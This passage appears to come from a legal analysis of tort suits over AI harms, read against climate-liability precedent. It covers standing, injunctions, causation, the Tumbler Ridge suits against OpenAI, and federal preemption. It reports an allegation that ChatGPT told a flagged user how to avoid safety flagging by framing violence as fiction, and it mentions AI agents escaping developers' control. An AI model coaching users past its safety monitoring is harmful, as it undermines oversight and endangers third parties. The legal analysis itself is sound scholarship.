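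Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits, met this obstacle when it challenged a federal safety standard for tyre-pressure monitors as too weak. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a federal appeal court said that standing required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase taken into account. The group later lost for lack of standing. In 1996, another panel of the same court had said that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability needed for standing. The 1996 approach is better for catastrophes, because a test based only on probability treats a 1% chance of a broken window the same as a 1% chance of a ruined city.

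State courts can set their own rules on standing. In California, an attorney general can sue without having been injured, while the nonprofits, like LASST, cite the resources they diverted from other work as their injury. If a company moves such a case to federal court and the judge finds no federal standing, the judge must normally send it back to state court. Hunt might therefore have done better if he had started in a Hawaii state court, whose rules he considered more generous.

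The standing requirement can also block a government that sues to prevent another lawsuit. In April 2025 the United States sued Hawaii to stop it from suing fossil-fuel companies over climate change. Hawaii filed its suit the next day, and a federal judge later dismissed the United States' case for lack of standing, in *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026). The federal government could face the same problem if it sued to protect AI developers before a state had sued them.

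### How likely the harm must be

To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a claimant with standing must still show that it will probably win and that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. California judges combine these questions into two: how likely the claimant is to win, and which side would suffer more before trial from a wrong decision on the injunction. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public body will probably prove a violation of a law that provides for injunctions, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

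Courts can consider such requests quickly. A woman suing as Jane Doe filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco on 9 April 2026, and *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026) lists a hearing four days later.

If a catastrophe is likely at all, a plaintiff can easily show that the harm would be irreparable. As evidence, the nonprofits cite a 10 November filing with the US securities regulator in which Anthropic said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If nobody can insure or pay for a loss, damages cannot put it right.

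Proving the harm is likely is much harder. In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), an English paper-maker wanted to stop a neighbour from piling chemical waste beside the river that supplied his mill. The judge refused because the danger was not imminent, but left him free to sue again if it became imminent. American courts have sometimes acted earlier. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a toxic-waste site above an abandoned mine and remove the waste, although nothing had yet leaked. The majority thought harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan, who agreed with the result, would have accepted a lower probability because the possible harm was so severe.

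These approaches could lead to different results in the power-outage example. Without the precaution, the chance of an outage is 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 3% over 30 years. In *Lliuya v. RWE*, the German court rejected the farmer's claim on evidence of a 1% chance that a flood would reach his house over the same period. Three per cent would still fall well short of "likely" or "highly probable". On Ryan's reasoning, however, a judge could order the precaution because it costs $20 million, which is very little compared with a $30 billion loss.

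The judge could also learn little about the probability of a large incident from the record of smaller ones. Suppose that OpenAI lost control of its agents 80 times a year and that one such event in 80,000 caused a regional blackout. The annual risk of a blackout would then be about 1 in 1,000. But 80 events without a blackout would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 27 per event, so the judge could not distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 80,000. Climate claimants had a much easier task because the sea had already risen and further warming would raise it more, whereas an AI catastrophe might be quite unlike the break-ins that came before it.

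California can avoid most of this difficulty by asking the court to prevent more break-ins, which are likely and measurable. A precaution against a small intrusion may also prevent a disaster, and the state does not have to prove how likely the disaster is.

A defendant can also weaken the case for an injunction by stopping the conduct at issue. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that, after Florida asked for an injunction, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. Courts are wary of this defence because a company that stops voluntarily can start again. But California judges still require some reason to expect that the conduct will recur, and a claimant would have to explain why the promised safeguards will not work.

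To get a temporary freeze, the nonprofits would also normally have to post a bond under California law, to cover the developers' losses in case the order turns out to have been wrong. The five frontier developers could claim billions of dollars for a delay of a few months, far more than the four nonprofits could guarantee. Public bodies do not have to post a bond. The judge would also have to consider the wider economic cost. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

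### Executives' warnings as evidence

The nonprofits rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and that Elon Musk spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements as hearsay, but they make an exception for a party's own statements when the other side uses them against it.

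This exception covers less than the nonprofits need. Amodei's estimate is an admission by Anthropic, not by Google or Meta. Musk spoke before SpaceX had an AI business, so the company can deny that he spoke for it. The nonprofits also quote David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, who thinks the risks are much larger than those of a nuclear meltdown. He no longer speaks for OpenAI and would have to testify, but his testimony might be more useful than the executives' remarks because he could describe what he saw there.

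The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, which was the decisive issue in California's lead-paint case. They are much weaker evidence that harm is imminent. Amodei's 25% estimate had no date, was not limited to extinction, and was not about Anthropic's next model. Spread evenly over 20 years, it would be about 1.4% a year for every kind of very bad outcome from AI development worldwide. The nonprofits would still have to show how much of that risk would come from these five companies' next models. An engineer's internal message about a particular test would be more persuasive than a chief executive's general estimate, even if the message never mentioned extinction.

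Companies have also been sued over statements supporting a slowdown. In September 2026, after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and other executives publicly agreed, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company, alleging an illegal agreement not to compete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Claimants are therefore using the executives' fears against the companies both for continuing and for discussing a slowdown. If a judge ordered all the companies to slow down after a contested hearing, they would have a good defense against the subscribers' claim, because they would be following a court order rather than an agreement among themselves.

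### Whether a judge can supervise the order

An injunction has to tell the defendant what to do, because a company that disobeys it can be in contempt of court. In a current dispute over a Californian landfill, a federal court told the operator to set up an abatement fund before deciding exactly what else the operator had to do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *People of the State of California v. Chiquita Canyon LLC* that a preliminary injunction must identify the specific conduct it restrains or requires. The appeal court dismissed the case in May 2026 without settling the point, because it did not consider the order an appealable injunction.

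The proposed freeze would be hard to define. A new model might be better at mathematics than the old one but worse at hacking, and better tools can make an existing model more capable without retraining. A developer also cannot be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it, which the order would forbid. The court could limit computing power instead, but companies keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. Even Phil Aroneanu, who heads the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says that a pause must specify which work has to stop and how anyone will verify compliance, and that this requires government inspections, according to UA.News. These conditions are sensible, but a regulator is better suited to meeting them than a court.

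Judges have supervised technology companies before. When Microsoft settled the US government's antitrust case, the 2002 final judgment created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's staff, records and source code, and the arrangement lasted until 2011. A similar committee could check whether OpenAI's test machines have a route to the internet and whether someone responds to alarms. To enforce the freeze, inspectors would have to follow research at five competing companies and decide, each time a model improved, whether it had become more capable in the sense the judge meant.

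## Proving who caused the loss

A claimant who has shown that a developer was careless or strictly liable still has to prove that the developer caused her loss. Lawyers distinguish factual cause, which exists if the loss would not have happened "but for" the developer's conduct, from proximate cause, which requires a close enough link between the conduct and the loss. If a patient dies when the power outage stops her ventilator, but she would have died that evening anyway, there is no factual cause. A man who buys a generator because of the outage and drops it on his foot a month later can show factual cause, but a judge would be very unlikely to find proximate cause.

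Climate claimants struggle mainly to prove factual cause, because everyone's emissions mix in one atmosphere. After an AI disaster, investigators may well be able to identify the model that caused the harm, but it is harder to establish which of the developer's decisions contributed to it and how much of the blame belongs to other people.

### Lliuya v. RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, owns a house in Huaraz, about 25 kilometres from a glacial lake. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE in Essen, where it is based. He argued that carbon dioxide from its power stations had helped to melt the glacier, raising the risk that the lake would flood his home. He relied on a study that attributed 0.38% of all industrial carbon emissions to RWE, according to TerraDaily, and asked for €17,000 towards flood defences. Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025) explains that he wanted the company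 to pay only a share of the cost that matched its share of emissions. On that basis, covering the whole cost would take more than 260 companies with emissions as large as RWE's.

Lliuya did not have to prove carelessness because, according to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, section 1004 of the German Civil Code applies regardless of fault. It lets owners act against whoever is responsible for an imminent interference with their property, and that party must pay to remove the danger. The Essen court dismissed the case in 2016, but the Higher Regional Court in Hamm let his appeal go ahead in 2017. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) describes a site visit to Peru in May 2022 and a two-day hearing of experts in March 2025.

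The Hamm court dismissed the appeal on 28 May 2025, but it used about 60 pages of its judgment to explain why large emitters can, in general, be liable under German private law for climate harm (Verfassungsblog, 2025). RWE had called it "an irreconcilable contradiction" for the state to permit emissions and later impose liability for them. The judges thought neither the permits nor the distance between Germany and Peru ruled out a claim.

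Lliuya lost because the danger to his house was not imminent. Two court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about 1%, and expected water no more than 20 centimetres deep, which would not harm the structure. According to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025), Lliuya's own expert put the chance at 10% or even 20%, because thawing permafrost was weakening the rock. The court preferred its own experts, so it did not have to decide whether RWE's emissions had raised the risk, and it never assessed the science linking emissions to the danger, according to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025).

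The Hamm court's 60-page judgment is more significant than RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) suggests, although other German courts do not have to follow it. RWE presents the result as a failed attempt by campaigners to create a precedent. In *Corporate Climate Litigation in Europe*, Setzer, Koistinen and colleagues (2026) treat claims for proportionate damages from large emitters as one of the two main lines of European climate litigation against companies. The same principle could apply to AI if many developers' models contributed to one gradual harm, such as a steady rise in automated fraud, but a claimant harmed by a single escaped agent would not need it.

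### Tracing a loss to one emitter

If the Hamm court had reached the question of cause, it would have needed evidence linking RWE's emissions to warming and warming to a particular local danger. Callahan and Mankin (2025) argue in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* that scientists can now supply such evidence for extreme heat.

The study compares the real world with a simulated one without a single company's emissions, including those from customers who burn its fuel. A simple climate model, run more than 1,000 times with different settings, gives the difference in global temperature. Statistical relationships from 80 detailed climate simulations convert this into a change in the temperature of each region's five hottest days of the year. An economic formula based on past heat then estimates the lost income. For Chevron, the estimates are about 0.025°C of global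 warming in 2020 and $1.98 trillion in lost income worldwide between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion for the lost income. The estimated loss for all 111 companies in the study is $28 trillion.

Lawsuits are often about one event, and estimates for single events are much less certain. Chevron's estimated contribution to losses from the 2010 Russian heatwave is $2.8 billion, but the 90% range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. A civil court only has to find that a loss was more likely than not, so the estimate might be enough to show that Chevron did some harm, but it would give a judge little help in setting damages.

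The answer also depends on a legal choice about when to start counting. A company responsible for 5% of global emissions caused $4.2 trillion in heat losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change.

The study's calculation requires warming to be costly but not catastrophic. This weakens the objection by Everett and Tomb (2025), in *The Faux Science of Outlawing Fossil Fuels*, that the study assumes without proof that emissions cause catastrophic warming. Catanoso, in *Study in Nature lays out new pathway to assess climate liability*, points out more usefully that the method covers only heat. A victim of Hurricane Helene in North Carolina would have to show how warming heated the Gulf of Mexico, how that added moisture to the storm, and how the moisture worsened the flood. The figures also describe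 average income across whole regions, but courts award damages to particular plaintiffs for their own losses.

The most serious difficulty is in the "but for" comparison. Callahan and Mankin remove a company's emissions but assume the rest of the oil trade stays the same. If Chevron had never produced any oil, other companies would probably have sold some of what it sold. This argument about competitors helped Shell in the Netherlands. The study therefore estimates the effect of Chevron's emissions, which is not quite the same as how much less harm there would have been without Chevron.

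### Which model, and which mistake

The claimant has much less to prove in a case like the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI has identified the agents as its own and investigators have recovered records of their actions. But in negligence, the claimant must also prove that the loss would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. A developer that skipped a precaution is not liable if the agent would have escaped even with it.

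Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about toxic chemicals, where statistics can sometimes substitute for direct proof of causation. If exposure to a chemical multiplies the risk of a disease by *R*, the chance that an exposed patient would have stayed healthy without the exposure is roughly 1 − 1/*R*. Callahan and Mankin describe the same reasoning in the earliest proposal for climate liability, under which warming that triples the risk of a flood is responsible for two thirds of that risk.

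In the power-outage example, skipping the precaution multiplied the yearly risk by five. If an outage happens, there is an 80% chance the precaution would have prevented it, which meets the civil standard of more likely than not. But if the precaution had removed only 40% of the risk, the claimant would lose on this evidence, even if the precaution had cost almost nothing. A developer could skip several such precautions and argue each time that the missing one probably made no difference. The claimant should therefore plead them together, because three independent precautions that each remove 40% of the risk would remove 78% in total.

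Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, but a developer can rerun the test with the missing safeguard in place, which climate scientists can only simulate. OpenAI ran a version of this test with ChatGPT's surrounding software and instructions. By the same formula, a hundredfold reduction implies a 99% chance that those measures would have prevented the break-in, provided the experiment reproduced the conditions in July.

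Decisions made in training are much harder to test this way. If a claimant says that the developer should have used different data or rewarded different behaviour, someone would have to train another model to find out whether that would have prevented the loss, and the new model might differ from the original in many other respects. The claimant would do better to complain about monitoring or network access.

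The claimant also depends on the developer for evidence, because the developer has the model, the logs and the money for experiments. American claimants can demand documents before trial, while the EU's presumptions of causation help claimants who cannot get them. A court that let jurors infer carelessness from a malfunction would in effect let them infer this causal link too.

### Copies that nobody can trace

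Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine how the models behave, so an attacker can download a copy and run it. The victims then have no log to show whose model was used. The attacker can also remove the safeguards before the attack and delete the copy afterwards.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with a similar gap in the evidence. Judith Sindell alleged that she developed cancer because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and many years later she could not tell which one had made her mother's pills. California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

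Market-share liability fits open-weight models badly. DES pills all had the same formula, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the risk it had created. Models differ greatly in what they can do and in how easily a user can remove their safeguards. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not interchangeable. Market shares would also be hard to calculate for models, because downloads are often free and users pass on modified copies.

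Market-share liability is also roughly fair only over many cases. A company that made 20% of all DES would pay 20% of the damages across thousands of claims, which is about what it would have paid if everyone had known which company made which pills. After a single attack that did $4 billion of damage, a developer with 20% of downloads would pay $800 million whether or not its model was used in the attack.

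*Summers v. Tice* (1948) may be a better precedent. Two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove the shot was not his. If only two or three open-weight models could have carried out an attack, and their developers had all released them carelessly, a court could treat those developers the same way. This reasoning would not apply once a dozen models could have done it, because the chance that any particular one was used would be small.

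### When a criminal comes between

Even if the model is known, the developer may argue that someone else's decision broke the chain of causation. A deployer (a company that builds its own product on the model) may have switched off a safeguard. A user may have asked for help with a crime, or the victim may have failed to fix a known security flaw.

Courts once tended to hold that a deliberate crime ended everyone else's responsibility. Under the Second Restatement, someone else's crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The House of Lords used similar reasoning in the English case *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which seven young offenders escaped from an island while the officers in charge of them slept, and damaged a yacht. It held that the Home Office could be liable because preventing such harm was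 the officers' job.

A developer that omits safeguards against cyberattacks is in a similar position when a customer carries one out with the model's help. The developer would be much safer from liability if the attacker had used the model only for something ordinary, such as translating a ransom note.

After the Oklahoma City bombing, the court in *Gaines-Tabb* rejected the negligence claim against the fertiliser maker, as well as the product claim, because it thought the company could not have foreseen the bombing. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, however, a New York jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority, which owned the building, and 32% on the bombers. Security experts had warned the authority years earlier about a car bomb in the underground garage. New York's highest court overturned the authority's liability in 2011, but on the ground of governmental immunity. A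 private developer that ignored a specific warning from its own testers would not have that immunity.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

The largest current test of these rules concerns a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. She later used a second account.

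Families filed seven federal suits in San Francisco in April 2026. The claims include negligence, product liability, and aiding and abetting, according to Edelson (2026), their law firm. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that there were 41 suits by November, including those of the province and the school district. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. They also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the employees, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI says it saw no evidence of an imminent attack. It also says it would have reported the account under its later guidelines, according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school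 shooting* (2026).

The plaintiffs have two theories of causation. The first is that OpenAI's failure to warn the police led to the deaths. To prove this, the plaintiffs must show that if OpenAI had warned the police in June 2025, they would probably have prevented the shooting eight months later, for example by taking away any guns. The second is that ChatGPT made the attack more likely by indulging Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies.

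According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI answers that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell in November 2025 from about 30 messages a day to about three. These facts weaken the theory about encouragement more than the theory about a warning, because the police could have acted on a general threat without knowing the target.

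The second account may help the plaintiffs with both theories. One suit alleges that OpenAI's own help page explained how to register again with a different email address, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* recounts Mother Jones' later report that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violent scenes as fiction. OpenAI could reply that a user determined to have such conversations would have found another chatbot. The oil companies made the same argument about their competitors, but it is weaker here because another chatbot might have answered her differently.

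OpenAI's main defence is that it had no duty to warn anyone. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person their patient threatens. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A California statute now makes therapists liable for failing to protect others only when a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, so it may also matter here that the messages didn't mention the school. The families' best answer is that OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and discussed calling the police, which few companies do before a customer commits a crime.

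OpenAI has similarly argued that it could not have known the plans of the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge in another case thought claims about violence to third parties might be decided differently from claims about users' suicides.

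By early December no judge had decided whether OpenAI owed the Tumbler Ridge victims a duty or caused their deaths. The disputes so far have been over evidence. OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia, but the province argues that the chat logs and internal review records are in the United States, according to Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the chat material in the complaints secret. Only instructions for making weapons and one name would stay hidden. She rejected OpenAI's arguments about the Canadian police investigation, a federal statute on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy interests, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

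### Helping a criminal

The claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting is weaker than the negligence claim, largely because of *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to such an attack. The family argued that the companies had let Islamic State recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service they offered everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack. In 2025 the court relied on *Taamneh* when it threw out Mexico's suit against American gun makers.

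*Taamneh* does not bind California's courts on state tort law, but the Supreme Court based its reasoning on common-law principles that those courts also use. The families can point out that OpenAI allegedly knew about this user, and that a chatbot composes its replies to one person, whereas Twitter mostly carried other people's posts. The Supreme Court also left room for liability when a company supplies unusually dangerous goods, which might describe a model that can help design a pathogen. But knowing that a user is dangerous is different from choosing to help her, and OpenAI had closed her first account. A negligence claim does not require proof that OpenAI chose to help her, although the Supreme Court's doubt that platforms have a duty to cut off dangerous customers may help OpenAI there too.

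### Dividing the bill

When several parties have caused one loss, someone has to bear the share of any party that cannot pay. Suppose an attacker causes the power outage by misusing the developer's model through a deployer's product. A jury puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 20% on the deployer and 30% on the attacker, who has no money. The claims cover the $4 billion of death, injury and property damage.

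| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party owes only its own share | $2 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Joint liability, and the deployer repays its share | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion | Nothing |
| Joint liability, with the attacker's share split 5 to 2 | $2.86 billion | $1.14 billion | Nothing |

Under joint liability, the victims can demand the whole $4 billion from the developer, which must then recover what it can from the others. If the deployer is also insolvent, the developer bears all of it.

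Many American states have abolished or restricted joint liability. California keeps it for economic losses, such as medical bills and damaged property, but not for pain and grief. If pain and grief made up $1 billion of the $4 billion, the developer could owe at most $3.5 billion, which is all $3 billion of the economic loss and half of the other $1 billion.

The Third Restatement recommends that a defendant who carelessly fails to protect someone from a specific crime should owe the criminal's share of the damages as well as their own. Under this rule, the developer would owe $3.2 billion even in a state that had otherwise abolished joint liability. This seems fair, because the risk of such an attack is what made the developer's conduct careless.

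Without that rule, the amount the developer owes depends heavily on how jurors compare carelessness with malice. Many would put most of the blame on the person who meant to do harm. If they gave the attacker 90% and split the rest in the same 5 to 2 ratio, a developer liable only for its own share would owe about $286 million, and the victims would go without the attacker's $3.6 billion share.

The electricity company's weak security could complicate the division further. If the jury put 10% of the fault on the company, the damages it could recover would fall by a tenth. An injured patient would still be owed her full damages, but where each party owes only its own share, she would have to collect a tenth of them from the electricity company.

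## Federal preemption, free speech and platform immunity

A developer that fears what a jury will think of its safeguards may move to dismiss the case before trial. The judge then assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether the law allows the claim. The developer can argue that federal law overrides the state law behind the claim (preemption), or that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a model's output as speech. It can also cite Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

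These arguments can help a defendant even if they fail, because they can delay a trial for years. Boulder, Colorado, sued two oil companies in 2018 and is still arguing about whether it may sue. If California's case against OpenAI took as long, it would still be waiting for a trial in 2034, when an order about test procedures from 2026 would be of little use.

### How climate claimants came to rely on state law

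In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (*AEP*, 2011), a group of states, New York City and three land trusts asked a federal court to cap the carbon dioxide emissions of five power companies, which together produced about a tenth of the country's total. The claimants relied on federal common law, a small body of rules that federal judges have made for disputes such as interstate pollution.

The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Clean Air Act had displaced those judge-made federal rules. The test for displacement is easy to meet, because a federal statute displaces such rules on any question it directly addresses. The EPA had not yet limited emissions from existing power stations, but the Court thought it enough that Congress had given the agency the power to decide whether to do so.

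Kivalina, an Alaskan village of about 400 people, sued for damages because it was losing the sea ice that protected it from storms, and moving could cost up to $400 million. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the Clean Air Act also displaced claims for damages, although the Act gives victims no compensation.

*AEP* left open whether claimants could use state law, so New York City sued five oil companies for nuisance and trespass under New York law. The city lost in *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021). The federal appeals court held that only federal law could govern a dispute about global emissions, and that the Clean Air Act had displaced the federal claim for domestic emissions. The court rejected the claim over foreign emissions because of the risk to foreign policy.

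Hawaii's highest court disagreed in Honolulu's case in 2023, and Colorado's did in Boulder's case in 2025. Both courts reasoned that displaced federal common law no longer exists and so cannot override anything. That left only the question of whether the Clean Air Act itself preempts state claims about deceptive marketing, and both held that it does not.

An AI developer would gain little from copying the argument that worked in New York. Even if a judge agreed that only federal law can govern an AI catastrophe, the claimants could ask the judge to recognise a federal nuisance claim, because no statute has displaced federal common law on that subject.

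### Suncor v. Boulder

The Supreme Court heard Exxon and Suncor's appeal against the Colorado ruling on 5 October 2026. The companies say Boulder is trying to regulate global emissions with Colorado law. Their lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, warned that 90,000 municipalities could bring similar suits, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. Boulder says it is suing over deception that caused harm in Colorado. Its lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that the companies could go on selling as much fuel as properly informed customers wanted.

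The deception claims are hard to separate from the emissions. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* reports the companies' argument that misleading statements could harm Colorado only by increasing fuel use, which would raise emissions and warm the planet. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the Clean Air Act does not regulate advertising. Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit to those over tobacco and opioids, which state courts had heard, and called it "chapter three". But *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that she also suggested Boulder's theory depended on the companies' responsibility for excessive emissions.

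Justice Brett Kavanaugh relied on four decisions since 1972 that, in his view, make interstate air and water pollution a federal matter. In one of them, *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), people in Vermont sued a paper mill across Lake Champlain in New York over its waste. The Supreme Court held that under the Clean Water Act they could sue under New York's nuisance law but not Vermont's. Under this source-state rule, Colorado could not apply its own law to emissions from outside the state, which would leave Boulder with little to sue over beyond Suncor's two refineries in Colorado.

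The justices may never decide that question, because they can generally review a state-court case only after a final judgment, and Boulder's has not had a trial. Justices Clarence Thomas, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson asked about this. Shanmugam conceded that the companies' only harm so far was the cost of their lawyers.

Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in two other energy companies, withdrew from the case without giving a reason. If the remaining eight justices split evenly, the Colorado ruling will stand but will not bind courts in other states. *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) still described the decision as forthcoming on 20 November, and CBS News expects it by the summer of 2027.

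| Possible outcome | Boulder's case | Effect on state-law suits over AI |
|---|---|---|
| No jurisdiction yet | Continues in Colorado | None |
| Split of 4 to 4 | Continues in Colorado | None, because there is no national precedent |
| Companies win on the Clean Air Act or the pollution cases | Ends, or nearly so | Small, because AI has no similar statute |
| Companies win on the Constitution's structure | Ends | Serious for states where the developer does not work, smaller for California |
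| Boulder wins on the merits | Continues in Colorado | Helpful, because states would keep their tort law until Congress removed it |

The fourth outcome is the one that threatens AI claimants, because the argument for it does not depend on a statute. Shanmugam argued that a state may not regulate conduct elsewhere merely because that conduct has "attenuated effects" within the state. This was the companies' least successful argument at the hearing. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor, told Drugmand that the broadest theory "had a bad day". Chief Justice John Roberts noted that state courts already hear mass torts and complaints about the internet that involve conduct in other states. Suits over AI look more like those cases than like pollution cases.

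### Where the AI cases differ

Climate defendants arguing for preemption can point to a statute that gives a federal agency power over emissions, even though the EPA now denies that this power extends to greenhouse gases from cars. AI developers have no equivalent statute, and a federal policy of leaving them alone is a weak basis for preemption. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat's propeller killed his wife. The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it, but the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed because deciding not to regulate is different from forbidding anyone else to regulate.

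A hack or an outage also has an identifiable place of origin and of injury, unlike emissions. Even if a court applied the source-state rule to AI, many claimants would lose little. Suppose the developer in the power-outage example ran its test in California and the injured patient lived in Ohio. She would have to rely on California law, but she might prefer it anyway because AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming its agent. The parties could still dispute which state was the source if engineers in one state had run the agent on computers in another.

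Developers have a better argument when they object to one state governing a national industry. A company with factories in several states can run each one differently, but a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so one judge's order can change the model everyone uses. Blaze Media's *One atmosphere, 50 courts*, an opinion column on *Suncor*, objects that juries in different states could put different prices on the same emissions. Juries could also disagree about how much testing a model needs.

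Car and drug makers have faced that inconsistency for decades, and the Constitution does not generally forbid it. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. However, the Court held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that Alabama could not use punitive damages to change a company's lawful conduct in other states.

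The objection is therefore strongest against broad court orders. Florida wants OpenAI to stop developing new models until a third party approves its safeguards, which would let a Florida judge control work in California. Florida could still recover damages for a hack of a Miami hospital without controlling that work. California, by contrast, is asking its own courts to make a San Francisco company contain its tests.

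Developers could also invoke federal power over foreign affairs. According to Blaze Media, two federal judges struck down New York's climate cost-recovery act on 31 August and 23 September 2026, relying partly on this power and partly on the Clean Air Act. The United States and China are negotiating over AI, so a judge might worry that a state court order halting American development would interfere with those talks. An order to monitor a test more closely seems unlikely to do so.

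### Attempts to override state law

Congress could settle much of this argument by preempting state law, but it has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). None of the later attempts had been enacted by early December 2026.

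| Measure | Status | Effect on tort claims |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | In effect | None directly |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Recommendation to Congress | Would limit developers' liability for other people's crimes |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | House draft, later split into separate bills | Would suspend state laws on building models for three years, but keep general consumer and privacy statutes |
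| Federal Trade Commission policy statement (July 2026) | Proposed | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Introduced, and under revision | Would keep general laws but protect licensed auditors |

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president cannot abolish state laws. The order depends on court challenges, which have produced little. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before a judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

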